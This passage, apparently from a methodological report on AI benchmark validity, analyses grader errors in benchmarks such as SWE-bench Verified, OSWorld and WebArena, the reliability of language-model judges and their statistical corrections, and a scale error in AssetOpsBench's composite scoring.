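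Changes that broke the graders for 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld reportedly lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent for the benchmark, by 28 points. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so the agent would have had to solve all 13 with working graders to lose that much. That is possible but would be surprising, so it seems safer to treat 28 points as the upper limit on the drop.

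BIRD, the benchmark of database queries, also fails right answers when a question has more than one reasonable result. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one, but the grader accepts only the result in its key. Some keys are also wrong. Zhu and colleagues, using another group's corrections, put the share at 11.65% in a sample of 500.

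Their correction for wrong keys shows why the direction of an error matters. If *r* is the reported score and *e* the share of wrong keys, they estimate the true score as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*. This lowers the leading system from 74.9% to about 69%. The formula assumes that a reported pass is as likely to be wrong as a reported fail, which seems doubtful. A wrong key will usually fail a correct query, and will pass an incorrect one only if the system repeats the annotator's mistake. If wrong keys caused only false fails, and the system did as well on the tasks with wrong keys as on the rest, its true score would be *r* / (1 − *e*), or 74.9 / (1 − 0.1165), which is about 85% and higher than the reported score.

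### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-graded 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In each run, an agent operated a website or desktop software. Reviewers used the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots to decide whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected good work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear.

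Two language models labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure. For the other 46, the final label is the one that both models gave.

| Benchmark | Failures re-marked | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
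| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failing grades, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Grader errors account for 16 of them (10.7% of the 150). WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, and OSWorld's state checks missed valid ways of completing a task. Others came from broken tasks, which are failures of task validity. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and in another the agent met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

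The figures for single benchmarks are rough. WorkArena's graders made no detected errors, but with only 24 runs, their true error rate could be about 12%. The labels are also uncertain. Among the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one human group. That set was deliberately hard, since it included every run on which the models disagreed.

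Without screenshots, one model found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An auditor who has only text logs may therefore miss many of a grader's mistakes.

The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, whereas *f* in the earlier formula is the share of solved tasks that the scorer fails. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, with no false passes. If 10.7% of its 60 failures are false, it solved about 46 tasks, and the grader failed about 14% of its correct work. The assumption of no false passes is only for illustration. Dong and colleagues sampled no successful runs, and they point out that their audit doesn't measure false passes. It therefore can't show whether the benchmarks' total scores are too low.

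### SWE-bench Verified after human review

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some should fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

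SWE-bench's original tests rejected some correct patches, so OpenAI checked the benchmark more than most are checked, having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It kept 500 and released them as a "human-validated subset" in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138:

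- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
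- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since this audit did not include the other 362.

OpenAI does not say why three reviewers per task missed so much. One likely reason is that a narrow test looks reasonable beside the developers' own solution, and its narrowness becomes obvious only when somebody writes a different solution that works. Such solutions are common. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developers' versions. By 2026, OpenAI had many failed attempts at the tasks, which it could use to direct its reviewers to the suspicious ones.

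Narrow tests also gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly request, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's later history. An equally skilled model that had not been trained on that history would probably have failed. This is a scorer-robustness gap, because the grader's strictness made scores depend on training data as well as skill.

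OpenAI's figures on test faults mostly cover false fails, but SWE-bench Verified has many false passes too. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task was to fit a curve to two columns of paired numbers when some values are missing. An incorrect patch removed the missing values from each column separately. If one column lacks its third value and the other its seventh, the remaining numbers no longer pair up correctly. The patch passed because both columns in the test data had gaps in the same rows.

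Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for such cases on a large scale. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. A language model then wrote extra tests, first to cover relevant lines of code that no test had run, and then to catch deliberately faulty patches that the existing tests had passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The second-place agent's score fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and it took the lead.

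These results also bear on code coverage, ABC's example of an objective measure of test quality (O.d.2). The first batch of new tests exposed bad patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests aimed at code that had not yet run raised the count to 198, and adding tests aimed at faulty patches raised it to 251. The first batch may already have covered most of the code, in which case the small gain from 190 to 198 would understate the value of testing unrun code. Even so, a developer who satisfied O.d.2 with high coverage could easily have left most of these false passes in place.

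Stronger tests can also fail correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details of the developers' own patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. When the 53 tasks were left out instead, the tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. In another, 12.75% of 251 patches from a single agent were wrong but passed. The studies used different agents and methods, which is why Wu and colleagues decline to pool such rates. A false-pass rate between 8% and 20% seems likely for the agents studied so far.

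Part of the disagreement is about what a task requires. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to another program. They count 25 patches as wrong because the patches worked for text passwords but failed when the password was a number. But their summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test too wide, in which case the patches would be correct. Better testing can't settle such a case, because somebody first has to decide what the task requires.

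The two audits do not provide enough information to combine them into one corrected score. Suppose the leading agent had solved all 82 of the tasks that OpenAI found faulty, but bad tests had failed every solution. Adding those 16.4 points to its corrected 62.2% would give 78.6%, almost exactly its original score. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how false passes and false fails can cancel out.

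SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In one case reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that those models passed. Some of those passes may be false, since OpenAI also found tests that accepted incomplete work.

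### What reading the grader can expose

A reviewer using a checklist can find a fault by reading alone if it is visible in the grader's rule or the answer key. That was true of τ-bench's empty keys, KernelBench's fixed array shapes, CVE-Bench's log search and OSWorld's dependence on live web pages. The relevant ABC items point to where these faults are, provided the reviewer reads the code and the keys instead of relying on the benchmark's paper. Reading doesn't show how much a fault changes the scores, though. Zhu and colleagues had to run new tests to learn that KernelBench scores were 31 points too high.

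Questions about valid alternatives are much harder to answer by reading, because the reviewer has to imagine correct answers that the designers overlooked. Zhu and colleagues gave WebArena the point for O.a.1, on equivalent expressions, because its paper said that answers follow a standard format. They gave OSWorld the point for O.g.1 because its paper described checks that the key included every successful state. Dong and colleagues later found false fails of these kinds in WebArena and in the revised edition of OSWorld. Agents had produced the correct answers that the scorers rejected, so Dong and colleagues did not have to imagine them.

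SWE-bench Verified received the point for item O.d.1, which covers whether tests are verified, with a note that the tests came from GitHub and that the paper mentioned no verification process. That seems more like a reason to withhold the point. OpenAI's review by three engineers would have been a good reason to award it, but that review left at least 82 faulty tasks.

Some faults become visible only with time. A reviewer can see that OSWorld depends on live websites but can't predict which ones will change. Faulty tests can also matter more as agents improve, because they have fewer genuine failures. An agent that solves 30% of SWE-bench Verified fails 350 tasks, and the 82 tasks with faulty tests make up at most 23% of those failures. At 80.9%, the best score when OpenAI published its audit, an agent fails only about 95 tasks, and faulty tests could account for most of them.

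## Language-model judges that are inaccurate or inconsistent

Benchmark developers often turn to a judge because fixed rules mark so much correct work as wrong. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment by Gurram that compared automatic scorers with two human annotators. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. Substring matching reached only 0.049 against either annotator, while a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567. The two annotators reached 0.835 with each other. A panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding judges doesn't always help.

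A judge can therefore be much better than a bad rule and still make many mistakes. Its mistakes are also harder to find than a rule's, because reading the judge's instructions doesn't show a reviewer how the model will apply them.

### Four properties that need separate evidence

The four properties in ABC's items on judges (O.c.1 and O.c.2) are accuracy, self-consistency, agreement with people and resistance to manipulation.

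Accuracy and agreement with people are the same thing only when people set the standard. Whether the library agent's message gives the correct due date can be checked against the database, and a librarian can be wrong about it. For courtesy, people are the only standard, and it matters which people. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same machine-written summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, never rose above 0.247 between the two groups, so no judge could have agreed closely with both.

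Inconsistency sets a minimum for a judge's error rate. If each message has one right verdict, a judge that changes its verdict on 10% of messages between two runs must have an average error rate of at least 5% across those runs. A judge that never changes its verdicts can still be wrong on any share of messages.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found two judges that were consistent but often wrong. GPT-2, a small, old language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times. Llama 3 8B gave an identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But both judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human averages and were too high. Llama's correlation was 0.275 and its scores were about 23 points too high on average, while Qwen's correlation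 was 0.340 and its scores were about 10 points too high. The people agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.967), so human disagreement can't explain the gap.

Both judges were small, and GPT-2's answers are much worse than most that current benchmarks score, so the weak correlations are probably a poor guide to stronger judges. But the result still shows that a high repeat rate can't replace a comparison with people.

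Resistance to manipulation also needs its own test. A sample of ordinary messages contains no attempts to influence the judge, so good results on the other three properties don't show whether it can be manipulated.

### How often judges repeat a verdict

Repeat tests from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in their results. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. The judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its article (SummaC) and picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie (MT-Bench). Their verdicts were less consistent across runs on MT-Bench, where even the most consistent judge, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

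Stronger judges also score inconsistently. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between solutions, was 0.748 for a single score and 0.937 for the average of five. The paper calls the variation marginal, which seems to understate it, since about a quarter of the variance in single scores was noise.

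*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as its judge and repeated the judging ten times on a sample of 200 outputs per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores, but about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

Caban gave three language models the more factual task of recording which agreement statistic, if any, each of 55 papers on evaluation reported. Each model read every paper five times, and its answers hardly changed between runs.

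| Source | Judge | What it judged | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Llama 3.1 70B; DeepSeek-R1 distilled; Qwen3 32B | Faithfulness of summaries | 3 | Alpha 0.326; 0.628; 0.788 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Same three | Better of two conversations | 3 | Alpha 0.265; 0.507; 0.563 |
| *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 technical solutions | 5 | Intraclass correlation 0.748 |
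| *MÖVE* | GPT-4o mini | 200 outputs per task | 10 | 95% intervals for mean scores 0.009 to 0.021 wide |
| Caban | Gemma 4 31B; Qwen3 80B; Nemotron Ultra | A factual question about 55 papers | 5 | 100%; 98%; 95% stable |
| Tiwari | Llama 3 8B; Qwen2.5 7B | Quality of 300 answers | 3 | 97.3%; 92.3% identical |

The rows use different measures, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. Caban suggests that models give the same verdict on repeated runs when they are given the answer, and vary when they also have to supply the standard. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit Tiwari's judges, which scored quality and still repeated their scores almost every time. Their settings may explain this, since a model that samples its words with little randomness will give nearly the same output on each run.

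Raw repeat rates also include matches that happen by chance. Alpha and kappa both correct for these. Caban counts using such statistics on repeated runs of one model as a mistake, because there is no second rater. This objection seems too strict, since it makes sense to ask whether two runs match more often than chance even when the same model did both.

Turning off random sampling is an obvious remedy for inconsistency. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on SummaC, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs, so the drop is weak evidence of harm. The bigger drawback is that the judge then looks perfectly consistent but still makes errors.

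Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3's rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. If Qwen3's errors had been independent across runs, voting would have raised its accuracy to about 89%. Most of its errors must therefore have recurred, and more runs would not remove those.

Even the random part of a judge's error can decide a close comparison. Suppose the judge marks 200 messages from each of two equally good library agents, and 50 of each agent's messages are so borderline that the verdict is a coin toss. The gap between the two scores will have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so gaps of up to about 5 points will be common.

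### How judge errors change a score

For a judge that passes or fails each output, two rates determine how far the score will be off. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If *p* is the true pass rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

This is the earlier formula for a reported score, written in medical-testing terms, except that *p* now stands for the true pass rate instead of the rate of false passes.

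Suppose 40% of a library agent's messages are acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Acceptable messages contribute 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the observed rate and unacceptable ones contribute 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, for a total of 0.48. A better agent with a true rate of 50% would have an observed rate of 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7 because the earlier factor for gaps equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here.

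With these error rates, the judge overrates agents with a true rate below two-thirds and underrates those above it. An agent with a true rate of 90%, for example, would get only 83%. A benchmark that uses this judge could therefore overrate the first systems people test on it and later understate progress.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend inverting the formula, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

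*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first agent, this gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.40, the true rate. The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add to more than 1. If they add to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about quality and the formula divides by zero.

Evaluators have to estimate the two rates from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose librarians label 100 good and 100 bad messages, and the judge then marks 1,000 messages from the agent. The corrected 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If the librarians had ignored the judge and marked 200 randomly chosen messages from the agent themselves, the margin would have been about 7 points. With a judge of this quality,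 the correction saves labour mainly when the same labels can be reused for many agents.

### When the correction misleads

Reusing the labels is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every system. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the share of good outputs differs between the labelled set and the test set. That difference can bias prediction-powered inference, the alternative described earlier. Their result holds only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether the output is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the verdict also depends on which model wrote the output.

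Suppose agent A's true rate is 50% and agent B's is 45%. For A, the judge has the error rates given above, but B writes so fluently that the judge passes 40% of its bad messages instead of 20%. The observed rates are then 55% for A and 62.5% for B. If the developers correct both using A's error rates, they get 50% for A and 60.7% for B. B is actually 5 points behind A, but the raw scores put it 7.5 points ahead, and the correction widens that lead to 10.7 points. A shared correction divides every gap by the same positive number, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking.

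Fiedler found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two judges marked the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one no better than chance has a J of 0.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
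|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, Mistral Large as a judge barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A comparison that used one shared correction ranked the more accurate model lower, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

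Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system before sharing a correction between systems. This requires human labels for every system, which uses up much of the saving, and the result can still be inconclusive. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.253 to 0.016, which includes zero but also differences large enough to distort a close comparison.

### WebArena's unmeasured judge

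WebArena's developers never measured their judge's error rates, and without those rates no one can correct the scores. The judge scores only some of the information-seeking tasks, while fixed rules score most of the benchmark. In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The answer key gives 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it. Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge accepts an empty reply on tasks labelled "N/A", so an agent that does nothing can pass them.

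The judge's errors are part of WebArena's overestimate of 1.4 to 5.2 points, but Zhu and colleagues give no separate figure for them. In their introduction, they attribute the 5.2 to string matching alone, so the judge's share could be anywhere from almost none to most of the overestimate.

WebArena is not unusual in this respect. Of the 55 papers that Caban surveyed, 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so this percentage is not an estimate of the rate across the whole field.

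### Three layers of validity

Caban also tries to express how such weaknesses add up. The model has three layers, each with a value from 0 to 1:

*V*total ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃.

Here *V*₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended capability, *V*₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and *V*₃ is how well the scorer's verdicts agree with an independent standard. If the layers keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole evaluation keeps at most 42%.

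Caban applied the model to four benchmarks, counting τ-bench twice for users who speak different dialects of English, and could not compute the total for any of them. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench are scored by fixed rules, so there is no second rater and, by Caban's definition, no reliability to measure. WebArena uses a judge for some tasks, but Caban found no published comparison of that judge with human marks.

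Leaving *V*₃ blank was better than inventing a number, but it could be measured for the three benchmarks with fixed graders. People can mark the same outputs, and their marks can be compared with the grader's, which is how Gurram obtained the kappa of 0.049 for substring matching. Caban's own procedure for new evaluations calls for such a study when the scorer is a fixed rule. The audit of 150 recorded failures described earlier did half of this for OSWorld's revised edition, checking failing grades but not passing ones.

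The values that Caban did fill in are also questionable. The τ-bench rows are for retail tasks, but their *V*₁ of 0.62 comes from the idle agent's 38% score on airline tasks. Its 6% score on retail tasks would give 0.94. SWE-bench's *V*₁ of 0.59 comes from the 41% of the leaderboard that changed after researchers added tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute that change to wrong patches that had passed on about 5% of the tasks, so the same evidence could justify a value near 0.95.

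Caban presents the inequality as a heuristic, not a theorem, and says it assumes that the layers fail independently. When every layer uses models from the same provider, shared biases could make the true validity lower than the product. But dependence can also make it higher, in which case the product is no longer an upper limit. If *V* is the share of tasks that a layer leaves sound, and all three layers spoil the same tasks, then 70% of the tasks in the example above stay sound, not 42%.

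### Do judge-scored benchmarks resemble one another?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Two tests of reasoning should produce similar rankings, and a test of reasoning should agree less with a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted similar rankings. They used a partial Mantel test, which regresses the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on both factors at once. When they divided formats into judge scoring and everything else, the coefficient was 0.526 for shared format and −0.058 for shared concept. Two benchmarks therefore tended to produce more similar rankings if both or neither used a judge,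 but testing the same concept did not help predict similarity.

The result is less dramatic when formats are divided more finely into multiple choice, exact matching of free responses, and judge scoring. The coefficients were then 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, both statistically significant. The study also concerns judge scoring in general rather than any particular judge model. Desai and colleagues scored each benchmark by the method in its own paper, so the judge model may have differed between benchmarks.

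Judge errors are one possible cause, since judges that favour the same style would raise the same models in every ranking. Another is that judge-scored benchmarks ask for free responses, which some models may write better than others. If free responses were the whole explanation, free-response benchmarks scored by exact matching should have resembled the judge-scored ones. They were instead hard to distinguish from multiple-choice benchmarks, which is some evidence that the judges matter. The evidence isn't strong, because answers suited to exact matching tend to be short, and Desai and colleagues had already excluded four exact-match benchmarks over formatting problems.

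A cleaner test would have people and a language-model judge mark the same responses on several benchmarks. If the benchmarks' rankings resembled one another only under the judge's marks, that would be a scorer-robustness gap.

### The AssetOpsBench judge check

The organisers of the AssetOpsBench competition checked their judge for only one kind of bias, a preference for verbosity. In the competition, agents handled industrial maintenance tasks and the judge scored each run on six criteria. Patel and colleagues later calculated 32 features, such as the number of steps, for each of 56 trajectories (logs of complete runs). Success correlated negatively with the number of tokens sent to the model (about −0.39), steps (−0.36), calls to the model (−0.36) and the variety of tool use (−0.43). They concluded that the judge was robust and did not reward verbosity.

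That conclusion doesn't follow, because harder tasks may take longer, and their own figures suggest that they did. Runs on work-order tasks, which involve searching years of maintenance records, sent an average of 244,000 tokens, compared with 35,000 for questions about forecasting models. The three hardest tasks in both phases of the competition were also work-order tasks. Long runs would have failed more often even if the judge had favoured length.

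An invented example shows how. Suppose that long and short runs on tasks of the same difficulty are equally good, but the judge is biased towards long ones:

| Tasks | Short runs passed | Long runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 40 (75%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

The judge gives long runs an extra 15 points at each level of difficulty, yet length and success are negatively correlated overall.

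Comparing runs on the same question would remove most of this problem, and the organisers had about 244 runs per question in the development phase. Even then, a short run might pass more often because it was better. The most direct test is to pad an answer with irrelevant text and see whether the judge's score changes. This would also test the effect of the final answer's wordiness, which the length of a run measures poorly.

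Patel and colleagues do not report judging any trajectory more than once or having people mark any of the 56 runs. The check therefore gives no evidence about whether the judge is consistent or agrees with people. They also acknowledge not testing the judge against adversarial inputs.

Some human marking might have been useful. One question in the final phase asked what types of time-series analysis the system supported, and all 35 runs received zero on all six criteria, including clarity and hallucination. Patel and colleagues interpret this as the system declining to act. That may be right, but on a similar question in the development phase, runs completed the task 79% of the time. The judge may instead have returned no verdict, and the scorer recorded zeros. Reading a few of the 35 logs would probably show which explanation is correct.

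## Composite scores whose parts are on different scales

As the first library example showed, a composite can put the wrong agent first even when its component scores are correct. This mistake is easy to make because a component's effect on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its nominal weight, the number it is multiplied by. If every library agent earned exactly 90 for its messages, the database work would decide the whole ranking even if messages had 90% of the nominal weight.

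### Nominal and effective weight

In 1968, Stanley and Wang gave psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a measure of a component's actual influence. If the composite is *y* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the nominal weight of component *i* and *xᵢ* its score, then the component's effective weight is

*εᵢ* = cov(*wᵢxᵢ*, *y*) / var(*y*).

This is the component's share of the variance in the composite, and the shares add up to 1. When the components are uncorrelated, each share is proportional to *wᵢ*²*σᵢ*², where *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of the component's scores.

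Suppose the library agents' database scores have a standard deviation of 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their message scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. With nominal weights of 70% and 30%, the weighted deviations are 7 and 0.06. The effective weight of messages is then 0.06² / (7² + 0.06²), or less than 0.01%. Putting messages on the 0-to-100 scale raises their weighted deviation to 6 and their effective weight to 42%. This is well above the nominal 30% because, on the same scale, the agents' message scores vary more than their database scores.

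Components with equal spreads can still have unequal influence if some of them are correlated. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration, all with the same spread. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both. The squared correlation with the composite is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could complain that teaching counts three times as much. Part of that gap comes from squaring. The effective weights are 39% and 23%, a ratio of 1.7, so teaching still has more influence. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) also warns that standardising components and summing them does not make them contribute equally.

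Paruolo and colleagues found large mismatches between nominal weights and actual influence in well-known rankings. In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but about 9% of the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators had roughly equal influence because they were strongly correlated. For five indices, they looked for nominal weights that would give the indicators the importance the developers had stated. In four cases, no set of positive weights could produce it.

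A mismatch is not always a fault. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the indices that rank countries, treats the weights in a sum as trade-offs that set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If both library scores run from 0 to 100, an agent needs 2.3 extra points for messages to offset one lost point for the database. The designers may want that trade-off, however widely the agents' scores differ. But an error of scale also makes the trade-off absurd, because with messages scored from 0 to 1, the agent would need 2.3 points from a component that offers only 1.

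### The AssetOpsBench result, recalculated

The AssetOpsBench competition, held in autumn 2025, made this error. It had two tracks. In the planning track, teams changed how an otherwise fixed system planned its work, and in the execution track, they changed how it carried out the plan. For each track, a team had a public score, which appeared on the leaderboard during the competition, and a hidden score from new scenarios afterwards. A semantic score, t-match, was the third component. Patel and colleagues give the formulas:

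- track score = 0.6 × public + 0.3 × hidden + 0.1 × t-match
- final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

Public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1, so it could change a track score by at most 0.1 points. Passing one more of the 11 public scenarios added 5.45 points, about 55 times as much.

| | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: public | 71.43 | 72.73 |
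| Planning: hidden | 45.45 | 54.55 |
| Planning: t-match | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| **Planning track score** | 56.528 | 60.049 |
| Execution: public | 72.73 | 63.64 |
| Execution: hidden | 45.45 | 54.55 |
| Execution: t-match | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| **Execution track score** | 57.318 | 54.593 |
| **Final score** | 57.002 | 56.775 |

The t-match values in the table come from subtraction. For WaterLevel's planning, 0.6 × 72.73 + 0.3 × 54.55 = 60.003. The published track score is 60.049, so t-match contributed the remaining 0.046. Its weight is 0.1, so its value was 0.46.

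Smart Maintenance Crew won by 0.227 points. If t-match had also run from 0 to 100, it would have added 3.5 and 4.5 points to the winner's two track scores, and 4.6 and 4.4 to WaterLevel's. WaterLevel would then have finished first, with about 61.21 points to Smart Maintenance Crew's 61.06. Patel and colleagues give the new margin as 0.126, but the rounded figures here give about 0.15. Rounding could explain the difference, since rescaling multiplies any error in the subtraction by 100. Patel and colleagues report that rescaling would also swap third and fourth places, which were 0.001 points apart.

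The winner's public planning score of 71.43 doesn't match the 11 pass-or-fail scenarios. Each is worth 9.09 points, so a team can score 63.64 or 72.73 but nothing in between. A score of 71.43 would fit 5 passes out of 7. The organisers evidently used it, because it reproduces the published track score. If the winner had received 72.73, its final score would have been 0.31 points higher, and it would have stayed first even with t-match rescaled. The reversal therefore holds under the published scores, but it depends on a 1.3-point difference in the planning score, which is less than one scenario is worth.

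### Other formulas, other winners

The scale error affected who won only because the official execution weight of 60% lies between two thresholds. With t-match as released, Smart Maintenance Crew finishes ahead of WaterLevel when execution has more than about 56% of the weight. With t-match rescaled, the team needs execution to have more than about 62%. At a weight of 50% or 70%, the error would not have changed the order of these two teams.

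| Formula | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | Leader of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 57.00 | 56.78 | Smart Maintenance Crew by 0.23 |
| No t-match | 56.96 | 56.73 | Smart Maintenance Crew by 0.23 |
| t-match × 100 | 61.06 | 61.21 | WaterLevel by 0.15 |
| Equal track weights | 56.92 | 57.32 | WaterLevel by 0.40 |
| Public and hidden weights swapped | 48.97 | 52.96 | WaterLevel by 3.98 |

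Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of execution weight, from 0 to 1, and t-match scale, from 1 to 100 times the original. The official winner ranked first in 44% of them. The average Kendall's τ with the official ranking was 0.61. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eleven teams make 55 pairs, so on average about 44 pairs kept their order and 11 changed it.

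The sweep includes weights that ignore one track completely, although Patel and colleagues describe the alternatives as plausible. If only execution counted, ninth-placed horizon would beat Smart Maintenance Crew by 0.005 points. Few organisers would choose that formula, so the 44% depends on which weights one considers plausible. A sweep over execution weights between 50% and 70% would have been more informative.

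The sweep also didn't vary the balance between public and hidden scores, which may be the most important choice. WaterLevel passed one more hidden scenario than Smart Maintenance Crew in each track. Weighting hidden scores at 0.6 and public scores at 0.3, instead of the reverse, would have put WaterLevel about 4 points ahead, a far larger change than any caused by t-match. Organisers who care mainly about performance on unfamiliar tasks would have good reason to weight the scores that way.

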